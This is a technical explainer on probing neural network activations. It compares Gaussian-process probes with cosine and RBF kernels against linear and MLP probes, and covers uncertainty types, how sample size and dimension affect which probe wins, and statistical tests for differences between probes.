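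The difference f₁ − f₂ now has a mean of 4.69, and the expected probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to about 0.98. The exact Beta distribution with parameters 5.1 and 0.1 also has a mean of about 0.98, so the approximation works well here.

### The cosine kernel

The kernel determines how far this update spreads to other inputs. Wang and colleagues use a cosine kernel:

k(h, h') = v (h·h' + 1) / (√(‖h‖² + 1) √(‖h'‖² + 1))

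The paper omits the squares from the denominator, but they are needed to make k(h, h) equal v, as the Beta prior requires. If c is the ratio that multiplies v, one "yes" label moves the mean of f₁ − f₂ at another input to 4.69c. An input with h·h' = −1 has c = 0, so its expected probability stays at 0.5.

Using this kernel is equivalent to appending a 1 to the activations, rescaling the resulting vector to length √v, and taking a weighted sum with Gaussian weights. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes cosine similarity as a linear kernel with normalised inputs. The method is therefore a Bayesian linear probe, and its expected probability crosses 0.5 at a flat boundary in the original activations. Rescaling also lets the ranking depend on the length of h, but this does not help with XOR because all four points have the same length.

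A GP probe is nonlinear only if its kernel is nonlinear. An RBF kernel multiplied by v also satisfies k(h, h) = v, so a researcher could use one in this method without changing anything else. If a paper reports "a GP probe" without naming the kernel, readers can't tell whether the probe could have detected a nonlinear signal.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An expected probability of 0.5 can mean that the probe has seen too few examples, or that similar inputs are labeled "yes" half the time. Statisticians call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatory uncertainty, and more labels reduce only the first.

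In the method above, an input unlike any labelled example keeps a mean difference of 0 and a variance of 4.80. One standard deviation either side of that mean gives probabilities from 0.10 to 0.90. If two labelled examples have identical activations but opposite labels, the mean difference at those activations is also 0, but the variance is 0.31 and the range is 0.36 to 0.64. The expected probability is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second is evidence that the label itself is fuzzy.

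Wang and colleagues measure each kind of uncertainty separately. Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(h), so it rises as the distribution narrows. Alea is the average uncertainty that would remain about the label if g(h) were known. It reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when g(h) is certain to be 0.5.

An example with olives illustrates the measures. About 60% of people in a 1978 study called an olive a fruit. The probe gave a probability of 57%, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63, so the label is fuzzy and the probe has enough examples to establish that. A second example uses an invented concept, "blicket", defined by labelling an olive in a martini glass. For an olive on a tree, the probe gave 91%, but with an episteme of only 0.49, so the high probability rested on very little evidence.

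A second example, with the image-and-text network CoCa, shows how much one label can change such a probability. Given one photograph of a rabbit labelled "yes", the probe gave another rabbit a probability of 0.96. Adding a dog labelled "no" lowered it to 0.6, because the network represents rabbits and dogs similarly.

The separation is reliable only if the kernel can fit the relation between the activations and the label. Suppose the label is the noiseless XOR of two activations and the probe uses the cosine kernel. As examples accumulate, the means of f₁ and f₂ become equal everywhere and their variances shrink, so the probe gives a probability of 0.5 with high episteme and high alea. A researcher would conclude that the concept is fuzzy, although the activations determine the label exactly. An RBF kernel could fit the pattern. High alea from a linear GP can therefore come from label noise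 or from a nonlinear code.

### Experiments on 3D Shapes

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested the method on 3D Shapes, a collection of generated images that vary in shape, size, orientation and the colours of floor, wall and object. They trained three small convolutional networks on different labels and probed each for warm or cool colours and for shape and size:

| Network | Trained to distinguish |
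|---|---|
| 1 | Shape, size and all three colours (64 classes) |
| 2 | Shape and size (8 classes) |
| 3 | The three colours (8 classes) |

The GP probe's AUROC was close to that of a linear probe, as expected with a linear kernel, and to that of a support vector machine. The GP and the linear probe needed as few as 10 examples for the colour concepts. Network 2 represented colour well despite its training labels, probably because colour is the only cue that separates an object from its background. Shape had no comparable use in network 3, and probes for shape and size scored low on it.

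The GP's advantage appeared when Wang and colleagues randomly flipped positive training labels to negative, so that an originally positive image kept its label with a probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They compared the GP with a bootstrap ensemble of 100 linear probes, each a logistic regression trained on a random resample of the same examples. For both methods, they measured the correlation between the true probability and the predicted one. The GP had the higher correlation at every number of examples.

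With a true probability of 0.5 and at least 8 examples, about half of the ensemble's predictions for positive images were between 0.8 and 1, and the other half were between 0 and 0.2. The average was right, but individual predictions were useless as measures of fuzziness. This is probably because logistic regression can fit a small set of labels exactly, including the flipped ones, when the activations have more dimensions than there are examples. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. The label noise barely affected the GP's ranking of inputs, and its AUROC stayed near 1 even when only a quarter of the positive labels were left unflipped.

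The posterior variance can also flag inputs unlike the training examples. Wang and colleagues mixed 1,024 ordinary 3D Shapes images with 1,024 images of random noise and ranked them by variance. They repeated the test with ten pairs of animal classes from ImageNet, such as dogs and snakes, on ResNet-50 and CoCa. On each task, the GP did about as well as the best of four other detection methods. Random noise is easy to detect because it differs from photographs in almost every respect, so these results are weak evidence that the variance would detect subtler changes in the data.

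### Nonlinear kernels on frozen embeddings

More recent work in language, vision and biology uses GPs with nonlinear kernels on fixed embeddings, which are activations used as a summary of an input. *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation* (2025) gives a reason to use a nonlinear kernel when matching items to a written request. Dot-product and cosine kernels can model a relevance score with only one peak in the embedding space, while an RBF kernel can model several. The same problem arises in probing when a property occurs in several separate clusters of activations.

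The RBF and Matérn kernels rely on distance, so they suit a probe only if nearby representations tend to have similar values of the property being probed. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) uses a Matérn GP on fixed language-model embeddings to model the results of chemistry experiments. The GP tunes only a length scale, two variances and a constant mean, so it cannot compensate for embeddings in which chemically similar inputs lie far apart. The paper addresses this with a deep kernel, in which a trained neural network transforms the embeddings before the kernel compares them. Like an MLP probe, a deep kernel can learn which directions matter, but it needs more labels than a GP on fixed embeddings and risks overfitting.

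*Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives some idea of how many examples such a GP needs. Its GP predicts from sentence embeddings how useful a text will be for training a language model. Results were poor with 100 examples, noticeably better with 200, and about the same with 300, 500 and 1,000. The method compresses the embeddings to save computation, and results improved as it kept more dimensions. These results measure the error of the language model trained on the selected texts, which reflects the GP's accuracy only indirectly.

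Saito and colleagues used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar images and four other collections as the unfamiliar ones, and varied the number of labelled images per class from 1 to 16. With 1, 2 or 4 images per class, their GP did about as well as a standard method that uses CLIP without labelled images. With 8 or more, it did better, and at 16 its average AUROC was 0.921, compared with 0.908 for the standard method.

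This is weak evidence for the nonlinear kernel. The final score weights the RBF GP on images at 0.15 and a linear-kernel GP on text descriptions at 0.85. Saito and colleagues also did not fit a linear or MLP probe to the same embeddings, so the experiment does not measure how much the RBF kernel added.

Protein research provides a more direct comparison, because laboratory measurements are expensive and datasets are small. In *Prediction of protein biophysical traits from limited data*, Ramon, Ni and colleagues (2025) predicted the melting temperatures of 640 nanobodies (small antibody fragments). They fitted seven regression methods to each of eight numerical representations of the protein sequences, several of them embeddings from protein language models. They tuned every method on inner splits and scored it on separate outer splits.

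GP regression and support vector regression consistently outperformed three linear methods (including ridge regression) and two methods based on decision trees. The best result came from support vector regression on embeddings from the language model ESM-1b, with a rank correlation of 0.816 on test proteins and 0.993 on training proteins. Such a gap is normal for a kernel method with a light penalty, and the test score is the one that matters. The seven methods did not include an MLP.

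*NbBayesLM* also predicts nanobody melting temperatures, but the best of its conventional regression methods was linear. Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero, outperformed the others with every protein language model tested and reached an R² of 0.62 with ESM embeddings. Ordinary linear and ridge regression had negative R² values on embeddings from another model, AbLang. The type of penalty can therefore matter as much as the step from a linear to a nonlinear probe, so a kernel that beats ridge regression has not necessarily found a nonlinear signal.

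*A systematic analysis of regression models for protein engineering* found that the choice of regression method mattered little when data were limited and the settings were carefully tuned. How the data were split into training and test sets could change the scores dramatically. The paper recommends choosing the method on other grounds, such as the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and found GPs particularly well suited to estimating uncertainty.

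A GP's accuracy can also level off early as training data grows. In *Energy-based generative models for monoclonal antibodies*, a GP on embeddings from ESM2, a later protein language model, lost only 0.02 in correlation when trained on 30% of the data. The smaller training set also greatly reduced the computation needed for each prediction, which grows with the square of the number of training examples.

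Frozen embeddings are not always the best input for a GP. *Flexible Kernels for Protein Property Prediction* builds kernels that compare protein sequences directly, using data on which amino acids tend to replace one another in evolution. When measurements were sparse, GPs with these kernels frequently outperformed methods based on embeddings from large protein models. A GP on the raw inputs is therefore a useful baseline for a probing study. If it predicts a property as well as a GP on activations does, the network has not made that property any easier to learn from that number of examples.

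## How sample size changes which probe wins

Which of two probes performs better can depend on the number of training examples, n, because more data reduces only one of the errors a probe makes. Approximation error is the error of the best function in the probe's family, and it doesn't change with n. Estimation error arises because n examples don't fully determine which function in the family is best, and it shrinks as n grows. Label noise adds error that no probe can remove.

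A simple probe family has little to estimate from the data, so its performance rises quickly with sample size and then levels off at a low value. A flexible family performs worse on small samples but keeps improving for longer. With enough data, it overtakes the simple family if it can express some signal that the simple one cannot.

Suppose h has 50 independent activations and the label is a number with variance 1. A linear function of h accounts for 0.6 of that variance, squares and products of activations account for 0.2, and noise makes up the rest. A linear probe has 51 parameters. A quadratic probe, which also weights every square and every product of two activations, has 1 + 50 + 1,275 = 1,326. If n is larger than the number of parameters p, least squares without a penalty has a test error of roughly

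s² × n / (n − p)

where s² is the variance that the family cannot express, including the noise. It is 0.4 for the linear probe and 0.2 for the quadratic one, which gives these R² values:

| Training examples (n) | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.59 | −0.72 |
| 2,600 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

At 1,500 examples the quadratic probe does worse than a constant prediction, although it can represent the exact function that generated the labels. A penalty would reduce its error at small sample sizes. The sample size at which the quadratic probe overtakes the linear one also depends on the size of the nonlinear signal. If squares and products account for only 0.02 of the variance and the linear part for 0.78, this happens at about 14,000 examples. If there is no quadratic signal, the linear probe wins at every sample size.

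### More activations than examples

Probes on language models often have fewer examples than activations, and a linear probe can then fit its training set perfectly whatever the labels are. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how far this freedom extends. His theorem concerns points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on as far as d allows. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label n such points "yes" or "no", a linear probe can separate

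2 × [B(n − 1, 0) + B(n − 1, 1) + … + B(n − 1, d)]

where B(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m.

The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. It remains separable with both labels only if some separating boundary passes through the new point. The number of labellings with such a boundary equals the number of separable labellings of the old points in one dimension fewer. For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are XOR and its opposite.

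By the formula, a linear probe can separate all 2ⁿ labellings of n points when n ≤ d + 1, and exactly half of them when n = 2(d + 1). With d = 4,096, these thresholds are 4,097 and 8,194 points. The separable fraction falls abruptly around the second threshold, from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1.2% at 8,400.

A linear probe trained on 1,000 examples of 4,096 activations would reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the activations encode the property. More flexible probes have the same problem at much larger sample sizes. A quadratic probe on the same activations has about 8.4 million parameters and can fit any labelling of up to that many points in general position.

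Real labels are easier to separate than random ones, because they usually follow some pattern in the activations. *RAPTOR* tested 28 layers on six datasets and found a linear boundary with no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. The true number may be higher, since the optimiser sometimes stopped before converging and could have missed a boundary.

### What the penalty controls

When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the penalty decides which of them the probe uses. The penalty matters most when n is close to d. With 4,500 examples and 4,097 parameters, the error formula above gives a test error about 11 times the noise variance. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) simulated other models fitted without a penalty and saw test error peak when the number of examples was close to the number of parameters. A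 linear probe with too light a penalty can therefore get worse as its training set grows towards d examples, and a nonlinear probe may appear to overtake it.

*RAPTOR* analyses this regime for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. It assumes independent Gaussian activations and a hidden direction that sets the probability of "yes", and it lets n and d grow while n/d stays fixed. The fitted weights then have a component along the hidden direction and a component at right angles to it, which comes from chance patterns in the sample. The probe's accuracy depends only on the ratio m of the first component to the second. For labels without randomness, the paper's formula simplifies to

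accuracy = ½ + arctan(m)/π

The ratio also determines how stable the weights are. Two probes trained on separate samples have weight vectors with a cosine of about m²/(1 + m²):

| Ratio m | Accuracy | Cosine between two probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.99 |

The penalty λ changes m, and accuracy may not rise or fall steadily as λ grows, so a researcher has to search for the best λ.

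The experiments in *RAPTOR* cover six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets, including sarcastic headlines and hate speech. The tuned probe chose its penalty from 100 values on validation data. The paper compared it with logistic regression at a fixed penalty, a difference-of-means probe and xRFM, a version of the Recursive Feature Machine, which learns its kernel from the labels. It measured stability as the average cosine between weight vectors after randomly dropping 20% of the examples, on half of the combinations of model and dataset:

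| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer | Stability (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 0.99 |

The learned kernel beats the fixed-penalty linear probe by 2.8 percentage points but trails the tuned linear probe by 0.3 points. Most of the apparent nonlinear signal at the best layer was therefore estimation error in the fixed-penalty baseline. The difference-of-means probe has little estimation error, since its direction barely changes when examples drop out, but it ignores correlations between activations, and more data would not correct that.

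The comparison slightly favours the linear probes, because the paper refitted them on the training and validation examples (80% of the data) but trained xRFM on the training examples alone (64%). The results also depended on how the data were split. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, the tuned probe led xRFM by 1.94 points when statements about the same subject could appear in both the training and test sets, and by 0.01 points when each subject appeared in only one set.

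xRFM did have a consistent advantage on one dataset, Cities. Averaged over all layers, it beat the tuned linear probe by 1.2 to 3.6 points on each of the six models. At the best layer both probes were at least 98% accurate, so a comparison at that layer alone would have missed the difference.

### Kernels in high dimension

An RBF kernel probe can approximate any continuous function given enough data, so its approximation error is practically zero. Its weakness is estimation error, which in high dimensions can make it behave like a linear probe.

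In the earlier case of 4,096 independent activations with variance 1 and γ = 1/8192, the typical similarity is 0.37. The squared distance between two examples is ‖h‖² + ‖h'‖² − 2h·h'. The lengths hardly vary between examples, so the similarity is about 0.37 × exp(u), where u = h·h'/4096. The typical size of u is 1/64, so in the expansion exp(u) = 1 + u + u²/2 + …, the linear term is about 0.016 and the quadratic term is about 0.00012, which is 128 times smaller.

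El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved that this happens for a wide class of kernels when n and d are of the same order. *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (2023) writes the result as

K ≈ α₁HHᵀ + α₂11ᵀ + α₃I

where 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. The first term is the linear kernel, the second has much the same effect as a constant, and the third acts as an additional ridge penalty. In the example, α₁ is 0.37/4096 and α₃ is 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26. Dividing one by the other shows that an RBF probe with no penalty of its own gives nearly the same predictions as a linear ridge probe with λ ≈ 0.72d, or about 2,900.

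A penalty of that size suits linear labels whose noise variance is about 72% of the signal variance. An RBF probe with default settings can therefore beat a linear probe with a light penalty, even though both are fitting linear functions. This advantage disappears when the linear probe's penalty is well tuned. According to *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022), when n is proportional to d, kernel ridge regression cannot do better than the best linear fit. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise concludes that kernel ridge regression learns at most a linear approximation of the target.

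Ghorbani and colleagues extended the result to larger samples, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and any kernel, such as the RBF kernel, that depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them. If the sample size n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express. Learning the quadratic part therefore needs n of order d². *Universality of Kernel Random Matrices and Kernel Regression in the Quadratic Regime* (2024) confirms, under more general assumptions about the data, that n of this order is enough to learn one quadratic target completely.

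The number of polynomial terms gives a sense of scale. A full quadratic in d variables has 1 + d + d(d + 1)/2 terms:

| Directions with equal variance | Linear terms, with constant | All terms up to degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51 | 1,326 |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 8,394,753 |

A researcher with 5,000 examples might find a quadratic signal in the first case but not in the second. If an RBF probe and a linear probe score the same at small n, the property may be linearly encoded, or the RBF probe may have had too few examples to learn more than the linear part.

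Ghorbani and colleagues proved that a probe with far fewer than d² random features, where d is the input dimension, cannot learn the quadratic part of a target function, even from unlimited examples. In their simulations, with input dimensions between 20 and 100, random-feature models did no better than a constant prediction when the target added some squared inputs and subtracted others.

A researcher can check whether a tie between an RBF probe and a linear probe is informative by planting a signal. They project the activations onto two directions, multiply the two projections and use the sign of the product as an artificial label. If the RBF probe cannot learn this label from the available examples, its tie with the linear probe on the real label is weak evidence of a linear encoding. High-variance directions make the test easiest, so it is worth repeating with lower-variance ones.

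### Effective dimension

Activations rarely have equal variance in every direction, so d overstates the difficulty. The participation ratio is a common measure of effective dimension. If v₁, …, v_d are the variances along the principal directions of the activations, it is

(v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²)

The participation ratio equals d when the activations have equal variance in all d directions, and 50 when 50 directions share all the variance equally. Calculating it requires no labels, but estimating it accurately takes many examples. With 1,000 examples of 4,096-dimensional activations that have equal variance in every direction, the estimate is about 800 instead of 4,096.

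Low effective dimension helps a kernel because small, evenly spread noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. For an RBF kernel, this multiplies the similarity between any two different examples by nearly the same constant, so differences in similarity still reflect the signal. In *On information plus noise kernel random matrices*, El Karoui (2010) showed that when data consist of a low-dimensional signal plus high-dimensional noise, the kernel matrix behaves, to first order, like one computed from the signal alone with a slightly different kernel.

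Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, worked out how strong the signal must be. In their model, d₀ directions have variance r², the rest have variance 1, and the label depends only on the d₀ high-variance directions. The sample size for kernel ridge regression then depends on a different effective dimension, the larger of d₀ and d/r². With d = 4,096 and d₀ = 50, the two measures compare as follows:

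| Variance of the 50 directions | Participation ratio | Larger of d₀ and d/r² | Square of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 10 | 2,285 | 410 | 168,000 |
| 100 | 162 | 50 | 2,500 |

The last column gives the order of magnitude of n at which the kernel starts to learn the quadratic part. The participation ratio is the more pessimistic measure in these cases, but it can also be far too optimistic because it ignores the label. If one activation has variance 10,000 and the other 4,095 have variance 1, the participation ratio is about 2, but a property encoded in the other activations would still be very hard for an RBF kernel to find.

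Preprocessing also changes the effective dimension. Whitening, which rescales every principal direction to the same variance, raises the participation ratio to d. This would remove the kernel's advantage on low-dimensional activations, so a researcher who whitens activations for a linear probe should not automatically reuse the whitened activations for an RBF probe.

### Predicting a kernel's learning curve

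Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, replace these orders of magnitude with a calculation. They approximate the kernel's eigenvalues, which determine how easily it learns each polynomial term in the activations. Each approximate eigenvalue is the product of a coefficient set by the term's degree and the variances of the directions in the term.

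The formula simplifies for an RBF kernel with γ = 1/(2V), where V is the total variance. If sᵢ is direction i's share of that variance, a linear term in direction i has an eigenvalue proportional to sᵢ, and the product of directions i and j has one proportional to sᵢsⱼ. For example, if two directions hold 20% and 10% of the variance, their product has an eigenvalue proportional to 0.02, so the kernel learns it before the linear term of any direction with less than 2% of the variance. An RBF probe on activations with uneven variance can therefore learn some nonlinear signals before it has learned all the linear ones.

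Earlier theory gives the remaining step. A kernel probe recovers on average a share μ/(μ + κ) of the coefficient of a term with eigenvalue μ, the same form of shrinkage as for the XOR points. Without a ridge penalty, κ takes the value at which the shares of all terms add up to n. The examples are in effect a budget that the kernel spends on terms in order of their eigenvalues. Solving for κ gives these shares:

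| Directions with equal variance | Training examples | Share of linear coefficients recovered | Share of quadratic coefficients recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 97% | 42% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 13% | 0.004% |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 71% | 0.06% |

The kernel needs about 1,270 examples to recover half of the quadratic coefficients with 50 directions, and about 7.9 million with 4,096. Both numbers are close to the counts of quadratic terms above. With 4,096 equal directions and 10,000 examples, an RBF probe would detect almost none of a quadratic signal, however strong the signal is.

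Karkada and colleagues proved their approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and tested it on photograph datasets, including ImageNet. It predicted test error at different sample sizes without requiring a kernel matrix. The photographs were close enough to Gaussian for the approximation to work, but it may be less accurate for activations that form circles or separate clusters. Researchers can still use it before collecting labels to estimate how many examples they would need to learn a hypothetical nonlinear signal.

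### When a small network needs fewer examples

Probes with a fixed kernel need so many examples in high dimensions partly because, unlike MLP probes, they cannot learn which directions matter. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a label that is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs. A network with one hidden unit learns it from roughly d log d examples, about 34,000 for d = 4,096. A kernel that treats all directions alike still has substantial error at any sample size that grows as a power of d.

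A network probe's advantage over a kernel probe depends on how much of the activations' variance lies in the directions relevant to the label. If the label depends on a few directions that hold most of the variance, the kernel's distances already emphasise them, and a kernel probe can compete with a network. If the relevant directions have no more variance than the others, the network should need far fewer examples than the kernel probe.

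In 2020 Ghorbani and colleagues compared a network with 4,096 hidden units to the neural tangent kernel, which describes a very wide network whose weights barely move during training. The inputs had 1,024 dimensions, and the label was a fourth-degree polynomial in 16 of them, with no linear part. Both errors grew as they reduced the variance of those 16 dimensions, but the kernel's error was much larger and grew faster. When they plotted the kernel's error against the log of the sample size divided by the log of the effective dimension, the curves for different variances nearly coincided, as the theory predicts.

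They found the same pattern in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. On the original pictures, kernels and networks had similar accuracy. Adding noise to the fine detail spread the variance over more directions, and the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's.

These networks were wider than most probes and had large training sets, so a 64-unit probe may not find the right directions from 1,000 examples. Karkada and colleagues also found that MLPs learned polynomial functions of image data in the order their kernel formula predicts. An MLP probe that learns its own features may therefore also pick up low-degree terms in high-variance directions first and miss a weak signal in a low-variance direction.

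### Measured curves

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, published linear and MLP scores for four frozen vision networks at several sizes of training set. Their FSprites dataset contains generated shapes that vary in two labelled properties, each with 14 possible values. They trained probes on a fraction of the 196 combinations of values and tested them on the remaining ones. The MLP had two hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives the accuracy of each probe:

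| Network | Probe | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Linear | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | MLP | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | Linear | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | MLP | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| ViT-Large, trained with DINO | Linear | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
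| ViT-Large, trained with DINO | MLP | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| ViT-Large, trained with CLIP | Linear | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| ViT-Large, trained with CLIP | MLP | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the MLP starts 0.04 behind the linear probe, overtakes it at about 75% of combinations, and ends 0.03 ahead. On the other three networks, the MLP leads throughout, by more at 93% than at 25%. Splitting probe error into approximation and estimation error predicts this pattern for a partly nonlinear code.

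However, the experiment changed the number of combinations as well as the number of examples. With 25% of the combinations, each value of one property appears with only a few values of the other, so a flexible probe can learn to recognise a shape partly from the other property. This shortcut fails on new combinations. Adding combinations weakens the shortcut and supplies more images, but the extra images may matter less. When Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on other splits, quadrupling the number of images without adding combinations still left accuracy on unseen combinations 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

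They also proved that two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to label all unseen combinations correctly if each image's activations are the sum of one vector for each property's value and these vectors are sufficiently independent. For FSprites this would be 28 of the 196 combinations, or 14%. With 25% of the combinations, the linear probes had accuracies of only 0.59 to 0.68, so the four networks do not fully have this structure.

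Uselis and colleagues used test-set accuracy to choose each probe's stopping point, which tends to favour whichever probe fluctuates more during training. The test set also changed from column to column, and at 93% it contained only 14 combinations. These choices could easily explain a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 on one network, but they are less likely to explain the MLP's lead of 0.07 to 0.12 on the DINO ResNet-50.

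*RAPTOR* varied the sample size without changing the type of data. It trained the tuned linear probe on six fractions of the examples for each of 12 combinations of language model, dataset and layer, and compared the probe's accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The rank correlation between accuracy and prediction had a median of 0.86 and ranged from 0.60 to 1. The paper interprets this as evidence that accuracy depends on n/d, but d is constant within each combination, so the test can't distinguish an effect of n/d from an effect of n alone. The paper also reports the best correlation over a range of penalties, which makes the agreement look closer than it would be at a penalty chosen in advance.

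The earlier comparisons at a single sample size roughly fit the theory. Logistic regression won most often in the study of 113 datasets, where n was well below d, and the MLP always beat the linear probe on the audio activations, where n was far above d. These studies also differ in the network, the property and the tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of n. Sample size hardly matters for some properties. For example, linear and Gaussian process probes recovered colour concepts from as few as 10 examples.

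A fair comparison of learning curves requires keeping the test set fixed and retuning the hyperparameters at every n. The best penalty and γ change with the number of training examples, so a probe that keeps the settings chosen for 10,000 examples will look weaker than it is at 500. Training an MLP for a fixed number of passes through the data also gives it fewer optimiser steps on small subsets, which distorted the loudness learning curve in the audio study. Early stopping with a generous upper limit on steps avoids most of this problem.

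## Testing whether a difference between probes is real

Suppose an MLP probe beats a linear probe by 2 percentage points. If the researcher ran the experiment again on new data, the gain would be different, and it might be zero. The uncertainty has four sources:

| Source | What could have been different | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test sample | The examples that score the probes | McNemar's test or bootstrap intervals |
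| Training sample | The examples that the probes learn from | Refit on repeated draws |
| Random seed | An MLP's initial weights and batch order | Refit with many seeds |
| Tuning | The settings that the search tries and selects | Repeat the search |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of variation affect scores on five tasks, four with deep networks and one with a small MLP. They varied one source at a time, using 200 training runs for each source within training and repeating each tuning search 20 times. Resampling the data changed the scores most. Initial weights usually contributed less than half as much variance, and tuning contributed about as much as initial weights. On the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling was close to what the limited size of the test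 set alone would produce.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar introduced a test in 1947 that compares two classifiers on the same items. Items that both probes get right, or both get wrong, do not help to decide which probe is better, so the test ignores them. Let b be the number of items that only the MLP gets right and c the number that only the linear probe gets right. If the probes are equally accurate, each of these b + c items is equally likely to favour either probe, so b − c has a mean of 0 and a variance of b + c. The test statistic is

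(b − c)² / (b + c)

With no real difference, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

| Test items | Only MLP right | Only linear probe right | Gain | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 2 points | 20²/100 = 4.0 |
| 200 | 12 | 8 | 2 points | 4²/20 = 0.8 |

The larger test set gives a result just past the significance threshold, and the smaller one gives no evidence of a difference. The first result is not significant after a standard correction that subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts before squaring, which lowers the statistic to 19²/100 = 3.61. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this correction to compare detectors of AI-written text, and uses an exact binomial calculation instead when b + c is below 25. For 12 against 8, equally accurate probes would produce a split at least this uneven half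 of the time.

Comparing the probes item by item is more sensitive than comparing separate confidence intervals. If the linear probe is 80% accurate on the 1,000 items and the MLP 82%, their 95% intervals (77.5% to 82.5% and 79.6% to 84.4%) overlap, although the paired statistic is 4.0. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) also notes that overlap between bootstrap intervals does not by itself establish that there is no difference.

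Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. If the true rates are 6% and 4%, as in the table, 1,000 items give a power of only about 0.5. The usual target of 0.8 takes roughly

7.84 × (0.06 + 0.04) / (0.06 − 0.04)² = 1,960 items

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated by simulation that, in one example, McNemar's test had a power of about 0.25 with 500 items and nearly 0.8 with 2,000. Low power also means that statistically significant gains tend to be exaggerated. Suppose exactly one of two probes is correct on 20 of 200 items. The difference is significant only if the same probe is correct on at least 15 of those 20, so any significant gain would measure at least 5 points, even if the true gain were 2.

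McNemar's test treats the two fitted probes as fixed, so a significant result is evidence that this MLP beats this linear probe. Other training samples or seeds might reverse the ranking.

### Bootstrap intervals for AUROC

The bootstrap can test a difference in AUROC, but McNemar's test cannot, because AUROC depends on how a probe ranks examples. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, calculates both probes' AUROC on it, and subtracts one from the other. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval for the gain in AUROC.

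Both probes need to be scored on the same draws, because an unusually hard draw lowers both scores. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this when it compares probes that predict whether a model's answers are correct. It also resamples whole questions instead of single answers, since answers to the same question are not independent.

The simple bootstrap can greatly understate uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found this for proportions such as accuracy, even when the test items were independent. AUROC has the same problem at the top of its range. If a probe ranks every positive example above every negative one, every resample also has an AUROC of 1, so the interval has zero width whether the test set has 20 examples or 20,000. For metrics other than proportions, the paper recommends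 a bootstrap regularised with pseudo-counts, which are a small number of artificial observations.

### Repeating the training

Refitting both probes on repeated draws of the training set shows whether the gain depends on one lucky sample. Li and Kim drew a new random set of sentences for each run of their difference-of-means probe and compared the resulting accuracies with those of null probes fitted the same way on shuffled labels.

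Seeds matter most for small, difficult datasets. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained syntax probes with three seeds. On one version of Gemma-4 the accuracies were 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625, while on one version of Llama-3.2 all three were 0.625. Every accuracy in the comparison is a multiple of 1/48, so the test set probably had 48 items, which would make each item worth about 2 percentage points.

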